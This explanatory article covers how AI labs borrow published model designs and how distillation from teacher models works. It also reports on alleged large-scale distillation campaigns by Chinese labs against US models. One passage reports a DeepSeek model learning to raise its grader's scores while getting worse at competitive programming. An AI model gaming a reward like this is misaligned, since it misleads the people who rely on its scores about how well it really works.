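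Moonshot used a different method to process long texts efficiently. It tested the main ideas for K3 in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model it published in 2025, and then scaled them up nearly sixtyfold. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. Each head has a 128 × 128 matrix that the model updates with every token, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Since the matrix cannot hold every detail of a long text, the other 24 layers use latent attention, which can access all the earlier text.

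K3 also connects its layers in a new way, called attention residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this adds about 4 percent overhead when training the model and 2 percent when running it, and gives a small but consistent improvement.

Some of K3's design resembles American work. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* shows that its routed experts process a compressed version of each token, at half the model's normal width. Raschka considers this essentially the same component as the one in NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot switched the 24 latent-attention layers to DeepSeek's sparse attention, so in those layers each new token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions.

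Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines designs from Moonshot and DeepSeek. It has 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 that use DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention, along with V4's parallel streams, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. A lab that starts from published designs can skip much of the work of inventing them, but combining them can still cause new problems. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) examines one such problem, which arises when labs use two of the most popular published methods together.

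### What US labs have borrowed

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, built Inkling from scratch but drew heavily on published work. *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* traces its mixture-of-experts design to DeepSeek-V3. Both models have 256 routed experts per layer, but Inkling uses six of them for each token instead of eight and has two shared experts instead of one. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling with the Muon optimizer.

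The company also used Chinese models as teachers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that it used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. According to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, the company used this data for the first step of post-training, and most of the computing after that went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling outscored K2.5 by 63.8 percent to 51.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

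Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, went further and built on K2.5's weights. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor continued pre-training K2.5 on text with a lot of code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in conditions close to those of its own product. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said Cursor had access to K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

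Methods have also moved from US labs to DeepSeek. DeepSeek cites OpenAI, among others, for a mechanism in V4's attention layers that lets a head attend to almost nothing when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. It cites Thinking Machines for the method that merges V4's specialist models into one.

All these examples involve labs that publish weights or reports, because outsiders can inspect what those labs built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Moonshot can, and they have probably found something in them worth using. Outsiders can't check, because these three companies don't describe the architecture of their best models. The leading closed labs may have adopted many more ideas from other labs than the public record shows.

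### What a technical report leaves out

Labs disclose least about their training data. DeepSeek describes V3's 14.8 trillion tokens as "diverse and high-quality", which is little help to anyone assembling a similar collection. Thinking Machines writes that Inkling's data was public, third-party or synthetic, which could describe almost any model's data. NVIDIA lists the labelling method for K2.5's training data as "Undisclosed". *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that Moonshot had not disclosed K3's training data when it launched the model. Gaps like this make accusations about where a model's data came from hard to settle.

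Labs rarely publish their failed experiments, though DeepSeek described two approaches it abandoned while building R1. Readers also need ablations, experiments that remove one component of a model to see how much it contributes. Inkling has four small filters in each layer that mix information from neighbouring tokens, but Thinking Machines released no ablation for them, so Raschka cannot tell how much they help. A lab that wants to copy Inkling must either run the ablation itself or copy the filters without knowing their effect. DeepSeek's disputed $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes the cost of such research.

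Followers have more freely shared their infrastructure, the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips spend time sending tokens to one another. DeepSeek wrote a program that hides this delay by computing on some experts while data for others is in transit. It made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong baseline, and DeepSeek has released the version for Nvidia chips. Moonshot published its code for running Kimi Delta Attention quickly, balancing work between experts, and running the isolated virtual computers used to train K3 on tasks.

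Free code is most useful to a company with the machines to run it. Moonshot AI recommends serving K3 on linked groups of at least 64 accelerators. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, said on the Lambert and Brand podcast *Open models recap* that just loading K3's weights takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. He added that preparing the model for further training would take a lot of engineering.

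Reinforcement learning environments may be the hardest part to copy from a paper. K3's training used 51 million virtual computers. A rival can download the software that runs these computers, but not the tasks and scoring programs that go inside them. Those take a long time to build, and a lab that has good ones has little reason to describe them in full.

Followers may increasingly be able to buy data and environments that published papers don't describe. When Nathan Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data the labs seemed to use. By July they were hearing of new Chinese companies that sold data and environments. Brand doubted that the labs had told them everything in April, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Brand also suggested that followers might later buy the same material as the leaders at a discount.

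### Why followers publish and leaders stopped

A company that is behind the leader has less to lose by publishing its methods, because the leader already has something as good or better. Publishing mostly helps other followers, and it also benefits the company in several ways.

The most obvious motive for publishing is adoption. K3's new attention method did not work with the usual way servers reuse text they have already processed, so Moonshot wrote the necessary code for vLLM, a widely used free program for running models. Without that code, other companies would have found K3 slow and expensive to host. Brand said that open-weight developers now commonly give hosting companies the weights before release, whereas a year earlier they left everyone to work out hosting afterwards. Alibaba has a further motive because it sells cloud computing, and Lambert thinks its excellent small Qwen models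 bring developers to its cloud.

Publishing also gets a lab free research. *Complex KDA* (2026) analyses Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and proposes a more expressive version. The project had funding from the European Commission and the Swiss National Science Foundation, among others, and access to supercomputers in several European countries. Moonshot can use the results without having paid for the work. DeepSeek also used its V4 report to lobby chip makers, calculating how fast the links between chips need to be to keep up with V4's arithmetic and advising manufacturers not to devote silicon to faster links.

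Publishing can improve a lab's reputation and help it recruit. DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness attracts talent. He also thought that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly. His account is partly self-flattering, but it is plausible because DeepSeek cannot match American salaries, and credit on a famous paper gives researchers something in return for lower pay.

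A leading lab has less reason to publish, since a published method helps every company that wants to take its customers. OpenAI was founded on a promise of openness but began to retreat from it in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In March 2023, it stopped describing how it built its main models. The GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Google DeepMind also became less open, though not to the same extent. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the lab had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

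Safety is a stronger reason to withhold weights than to withhold methods, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Publishing a method for shrinking a model's cache poses no comparable danger, so a leading lab that keeps one secret is more likely to be protecting a commercial advantage.

### Changes of policy at Meta, Alibaba and Baidu

If publishing suits followers and secrecy suits leaders, we would expect companies to change their publication policies as their positions change. Three large companies have done so, though their positions only partly explain the changes.

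Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety, and in spring 2026 the company kept Muse Spark closed. Meta still supported openness as a policy, and in July it was among 25 companies that signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Meta resumed releasing weights in October with Muse Spark Open, on stricter terms than an ordinary open-source licence.

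Alibaba long gave away its smaller Qwen models while selling access to its largest ones. In July 2026 it announced that its next big model would have open weights, which Lambert called a big change. At about the same time, China's president, Xi Jinping, committed the country to openness in AI in a speech, so politics may have influenced the decision alongside Moonshot's success with K3. Alibaba did release the weights, but under a restrictive licence. It has also published a paper on the architecture of its Qwen3.8-Next models.

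Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. But in June 2025, a few months after R1's success, the company released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models. Baidu opened only the base version of November's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, so outsiders have to do the post-training themselves.

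## Distillation: training a model on another model's outputs

Even a lab that publishes nothing has to show customers its model's answers, and a rival can train on them. There are four ways to distil a teacher model into a student, and which of them a rival can use depends on what the teacher's owner exposes. Some need only the teacher's text. Others need the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, which anyone can get from an open-weight model, but owners of closed models generally hide them.

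### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large network, or a group of networks, had learned into a single network small enough to serve to many users.

A network that chooses among several answers first computes a number for each, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

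qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose three answers have logits of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they add up to 1 before rounding). At temperature 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the two unlikely answers count for much more in the student's training.

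Those unlikely answers are useful for training because some mistakes are more reasonable than others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" alone contains no information about which objects look alike. At temperature 1, such probabilities may be one in a million and one in a billion, too small to affect training, so the researchers raise the temperature for both networks until the differences have an effect.

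The student then learns by reducing a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(correct answer, student at temperature 1) + λ × T² × H(teacher at temperature T, student at temperature T)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the target probability and q is the student's. It is lowest when the two match. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct answer, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much more weight on the teacher. They multiply the teacher's term by T² because raising the temperature shrinks its influence on the student's parameters by about that factor.

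"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller student network trained without the teacher made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the student's training examples included no 3s. After a correction for its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 when shown other digits.

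At each position, the student gets the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, whereas ordinary pre-training supplies only the token that came next. The developer therefore needs the teacher's weights or an interface that returns all its probabilities. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained. An outsider could not do this through an API.

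### Training on the teacher's text

An API customer can send prompts to the teacher, save its answers and fine-tune a student on them, using the same next-token training as before. Most people now call this distillation, though Epoch AI points out that it isn't distillation in the original sense.

The text carries information about the hidden probabilities, because the teacher draws each token from them. In the example above, the teacher would produce the most likely answer about 87 times in 100. A student trained on enough samples would have the same target as one trained on the probabilities, but it would need many samples to learn that one unlikely answer has a probability of 0.12 and the other 0.02.

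A bigger problem is that the student is trained only on text the teacher would write. When the student later generates its own text and makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text its training did not cover, so further mistakes become more likely. This problem gets worse as answers get longer.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids that problem. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Each token then gets a penalty:

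penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the penalty is −0.18, a small reward. The average penalty over text the student generates is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

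Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student did the arithmetic but did not account for the ice melting. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the reasoning before it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the student a single score for the whole attempt, however long it is. To compare this with distillation, Thinking Machines improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 training steps, while distillation reached the same level in fewer than ten and needed perhaps 50 to 100 times less compute in all. According to the company, reinforcement learning uses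 most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and teaching a known strategy takes much less.

The teacher has to supply probabilities for text that the student wrote, though not always for every token in the vocabulary. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes versions that use the whole vocabulary, a short list of likely tokens, or only the token the student chose. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used the whole vocabulary to merge more than ten specialist models into V4 because this made training more stable. It had access to the full probabilities because it owned all the teachers.

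### Using the teacher as a grader

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of an essay or medical advice. To train a student model on writing and advice, labs often write a rubric (a checklist of weighted criteria) and have a strong model, the teacher, mark each of the student's attempts against it. The marks become the rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student can learn from the teacher without seeing an answer the teacher wrote.

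This needs only text, so an API customer can do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way without permission. It also describes customers using Claude to write reinforcement learning tasks, which is another way to learn from a teacher model without copying its answers.

Grading eight attempts at each of 100,000 problems takes 800,000 calls to the teacher. The student may also learn to get higher scores from the grader without getting better at the task. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this happening with DeepSeek's own grader, a model trained to score helpfulness. In one run, the scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming.

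| Method | What the student learns from | What the teacher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | Weights or full probabilities |
| Training on text | The teacher's answers, with its reasoning if visible | Text |
| On-policy distillation | A score for each token the student writes | Probabilities for the student's tokens |
| Grading | A score for each whole attempt | Text |

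### R1 and its students

In the best-known test of training on text, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples generated with R1, going through the data two or three times and using no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's essay says these models had access to R1's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on samples, which anyone with enough of R1's text could have done.

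The table compares four of the students, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with R1 and GPT-4o. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, mostly easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
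| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The largest of these students kept about nine tenths of R1's AIME score with a twentieth of its parameters. It needs much less memory than R1, but not much less computation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower on science, where guessing would score 25. DeepSeek built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which accounts for some of the smallest student's mathematical ability. Larger students did not always score higher. A 70-billion-parameter student built on Meta's Llama scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter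 Qwen student.

This training took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute for V3's pre-training. But the student started from a base model that Alibaba had already trained with far more compute.

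DeepSeek then tested whether the same base model could reach that level without distillation. It gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science. The resulting model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, 91.6 on MATH-500 and 55.0 on GPQA Diamond, below the distilled model on all three. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it scored 40.2 and the distilled model scored 57.2.

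Reinforcement learning worked even less well on smaller models. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. A small model can apparently learn long reasoning from another model that it would not develop by trial and error. But the other model has to develop that reasoning first, and the comparison leaves out what DeepSeek spent on training R1.

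Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison using on-policy distillation. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on a teacher's text and scored 55.0 percent on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours.

Alibaba also measured the share of problems each model could solve at least once in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged at 90.0 percent, and distillation raised it to 93.3 percent, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem exam. This is weak evidence that distillation can teach a model something new, while reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable at what it can already sometimes do. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) similarly argues that a teacher's reasoning gives the student new patterns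 that later reinforcement learning can explore.

### Style and ability

Two years before R1, the evidence for training on a rival's text looked much weaker. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of these models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

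In automatic tests, however, the students were no better than their base models at factual questions, coding or general knowledge, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the student model also used one 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent before training on ChatGPT's outputs. ChatGPT, asked again, used one 83 percent of the time. The students also copied ChatGPT's authoritative tone, and raters without specialist knowledge often missed their errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of using imitation as a shortcut.

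Another result in the same paper fits the models distilled from R1 much better. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27 percent, most of the way to ChatGPT's score. Imitation worked on a narrow skill that the training data covered well, and DeepSeek's data presumably covered competition mathematics well too.

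DeepSeek also had about 27 times as much text, but quantity probably wasn't the main difference. *NaturalThoughts* cites work in which about 1,000 good reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its final answer) were enough to raise mathematics scores sharply.

The traces, which give the student the intermediate steps as well as the answer, mattered a lot. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, isolated their effect by having one Qwen3 teacher answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the plain answers scored 53.6 on open-ended mathematics, and one trained on the traces scored 74.7.

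A 0.5-billion-parameter student gained much less from the traces, 4.7 points, so the base model matters too. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it has. That view has held up rather well. By 2025, base models had learned far more mathematics, and reasoning traces were a very good way to teach them to use it. The 2023 experiments could not have shown this, since they used weaker base models and chat transcripts without long reasoning.

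### How gains grow with size and data

Boizard and colleagues trained student models of five sizes and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table shows the difference in score, in points, between students trained on reasoning traces and students trained on plain answers to the same prompts. Students in the middle column learned from 1.3 million general examples, and those in the right-hand column learned from 300,000 mathematics examples.

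| Student's parameters | Open-ended mathematics after general training | Open-ended general tasks after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +4.7 | −23.6 |
| 1.5 billion | +19.6 | −12.5 |
| 3 billion | +15.5 | −11.2 |
| 7 billion | +21.3 | −6.1 |
| 14 billion | +21.1 | −1.6 |

Training small students only on long mathematical reasoning badly damaged their general abilities. Students trained on plain answers to the same problems did not have this damage, so the long reasoning caused it. The damage almost disappeared in students with 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so the problem is probably less serious for a well-resourced follower than for a hobbyist.

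Training on reasoning traces also takes more compute, because they are five to 20 times as long as plain answers. Boizard and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed training budget usually did better to train a larger student on plain answers than a smaller one on traces. Traces became competitive only on open-ended tasks and with students of at least 7 billion parameters. A student could get most of the benefit of traces by training on plain answers first and using traces for the last quarter to half of its examples.

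Training on more of a teacher's answers brings diminishing gains. Thinking Machines found that an 8-billion-parameter student reached 60 percent on AIME after training on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, and estimated from the trend that reaching 70 percent would take about 2 million. Switching to on-policy distillation at 60 percent raised the score to 70 percent with about 77,000 more prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that this used nine times less compute if the teacher's answers already exist and about 30 times less if they have to be generated. Both figures assume that the trend would have continued up to 2 million prompts.

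The student's starting point affects how soon additional data stops helping. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), increasing the data from 16,500 to 88,900 examples raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 71.8 to 79.7 percent across five tests. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that already specialised in mathematics gained only 2.7 points, from 77.9 to 80.6. For both models, each of the last two increases in data added half a point or less.

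A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied students that match a teacher's probabilities during pre-training, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Without a teacher, a model's prediction error L follows a formula of this kind:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments, including E, the error that no amount of training removes. With a teacher, the student's error depends on its own size, how many tokens it trains on and the teacher's error. The teacher's size and length of training matter only through their effect on the teacher's error. As the teacher improves, the student improves too, until the teacher becomes too hard to match and the student gets worse.

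Researchers call this the capacity gap. Besides size, the length of the student's training can affect which teacher suits it best, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026). *AgentArk* (2026) reports a similar effect with groups of teachers. It distilled the discussions of several AI agents into one model, then enlarged the group from five agents to 20. As the group grew, an 8-billion-parameter student kept improving a little, while a 0.6-billion-parameter student gained nothing and sometimes got worse.

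A developer can check before training whether a trace suits a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does this by giving the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. If the student usually fails, the trace may be poor training data for it, even though every step is correct.

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is worthwhile. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training does as well as distillation, so a teacher saves money but doesn't raise the limit on what the student can achieve. If a lab would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, it is better to spend the money on training the student directly. A follower that uses someone else's model avoids the cost of training a teacher. However, it can't use this method on a closed model, because the method requires the teacher's probabilities. It also can't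 replace pre-training with a few billion tokens of API text, since V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens.

Owners of closed models can make their outputs less useful to rivals by hiding the raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. *Compress-Distill* (2026) gives some idea of how much this hinders a rival. It tested students trained on a teacher's reasoning traces after other models had shortened them. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6 percent after training on full traces and 83.4 or 81.7 percent after training on shortened ones, depending on which model shortened them. A 20-billion-parameter student lost more, falling from 84.4 percent to 77.6 or 76.7. Summaries written for customers may leave out more than these did, but a rival can evidently still learn a good deal from condensed reasoning.

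### Knowledge, breadth and trial and error

DeepSeek reported its students' scores on mathematics, science and coding, where R1's reasoning helps most. Those scores don't show whether the students were good at anything else, and the right-hand column of the table above gives reason to doubt that the smaller ones were. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

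Distilled models are particularly weak on factual knowledge. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions of its main ones, often do worse on tasks that involve a lot of recall. A few billion tokens of a teacher's answers can mention only a fraction of what the teacher knows, but a student that learns a method of solving equations can apply it to new problems. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that training a student to state facts it doesn't know may also teach it to guess.

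Thinking Machines used distillation to restore behaviour that a model had lost while learning new knowledge. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its internal documents, which raised the model's score on questions about them from 18 to 43 percent but lowered its score for following instructions from 85 to 45 percent. When the company mixed ordinary chat into the training data, the scores were 36 and 79 percent. It then used the original Qwen model as a teacher, and the scores rose to 41 and 83 percent. The teacher could restore the lost behaviour with little compute, but it had never seen the documents, so the knowledge had to come from the documents themselves.

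Long tasks with software tools are also hard to teach by distillation, because an agent that edits the wrong file has to notice and recover, and a perfect example from the teacher never includes that mistake. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning across many kinds of environment usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successes and failures. A lab that distils another's model will still need the environments, the software to run them and the chips.

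DeepSeek reached much the same conclusion. It expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled students substantially, but left that for others to try. It also thought that surpassing human abilities might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation is better seen as a cheap way to start that process from a higher level, and a student that continues training without its teacher may surpass it.

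### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI has tentatively estimated how much distillation helps a lab with little compute. It first compared models distilled from R1 with models trained in other ways. The other models needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the distilled models on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. This wide range suggests that the compute saved depends heavily on the choice of test, so Epoch AI looked for models that had kept a broad set of abilities.

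Olmo 3, a fully open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models are the same size, that means about a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

The other example was OpenAI's mini models, which run so fast that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. They still do only slightly worse on many benchmarks, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. Those comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because people also rated the 2023 imitation models highly. OpenAI also owns the larger models, so it can train on their output probabilities, which a rival working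 through the API can't do.

Epoch AI concludes from this evidence, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, and for a narrow skill by much more. It doubts that this would make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. That seems a fair reading, but neither Olmo 3 nor the mini models show how much compute a large lab would save by distilling a rival's closed model. Such a lab would have only text, much of it without the full reasoning, and would be trying to build a model about as large as its teacher.

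## How much followers owe to distillation

US officials think Chinese labs have kept up mainly by distilling American models without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

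Anthropic, which has published the most detailed accusations, takes a middle position. It claims that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models.

There is good evidence that Chinese labs collected American models' answers on a huge scale, but it is much less clear how much this improved their own models.

### The campaigns

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google complained of a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

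In its first disclosure, on 23 February, Anthropic reported much larger numbers. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. It said it had used technical records attached to the requests to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that such records also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

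Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest model's answers were worth having, and it must already have had software ready to switch models.

In June, Anthropic made a second accusation, this time against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the alleged traffic at more than 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and reported far more traffic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the count for Alibaba, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude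 en secreto* (2026) gives the counts for three other labs.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Lab | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Before 23 February | More than 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Before 23 February | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Before 23 February | More than 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | More than 28.8 million |
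| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | June and July | More than 3.4 million |

The September counts for these four labs come to about 190 million. Adding the June figure to that total would probably count many exchanges twice, because the two periods for Alibaba overlap by more than a month. The growth from February to September is also hard to interpret, because the labs may have stepped up their campaigns, but Anthropic was also getting better at spotting them.

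Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describe a wider effort. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

In November, Reuters reported that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Many of the researchers were open about this. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce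 training material in languages other than Chinese.

These projects mostly trained smaller models for limited purposes. Government documents likewise encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, and NDTV notes that none of them tells companies to distil American models. The review is good evidence that distillation is common in China, but it contains little about how labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot build their largest models.

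### What an exchange is worth

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is essential to Chinese labs. The scale shows that the labs wanted the data, since they spent money and effort collecting it. But if data is cheap enough, a lab will pay for it even when it improves the model only slightly, so the size of a campaign is a poor guide to how much the model improved.

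Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, converted the February counts into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for two of the labs combined, most of them MiniMax's. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks using ten times as much would be reasonable. So MiniMax had enough text to make a real difference to its post-training.

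Lambert also calls quantity a crude measure. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. A lab needs skilled people and many experiments to filter the text and work out how to combine it with everything else in its training.

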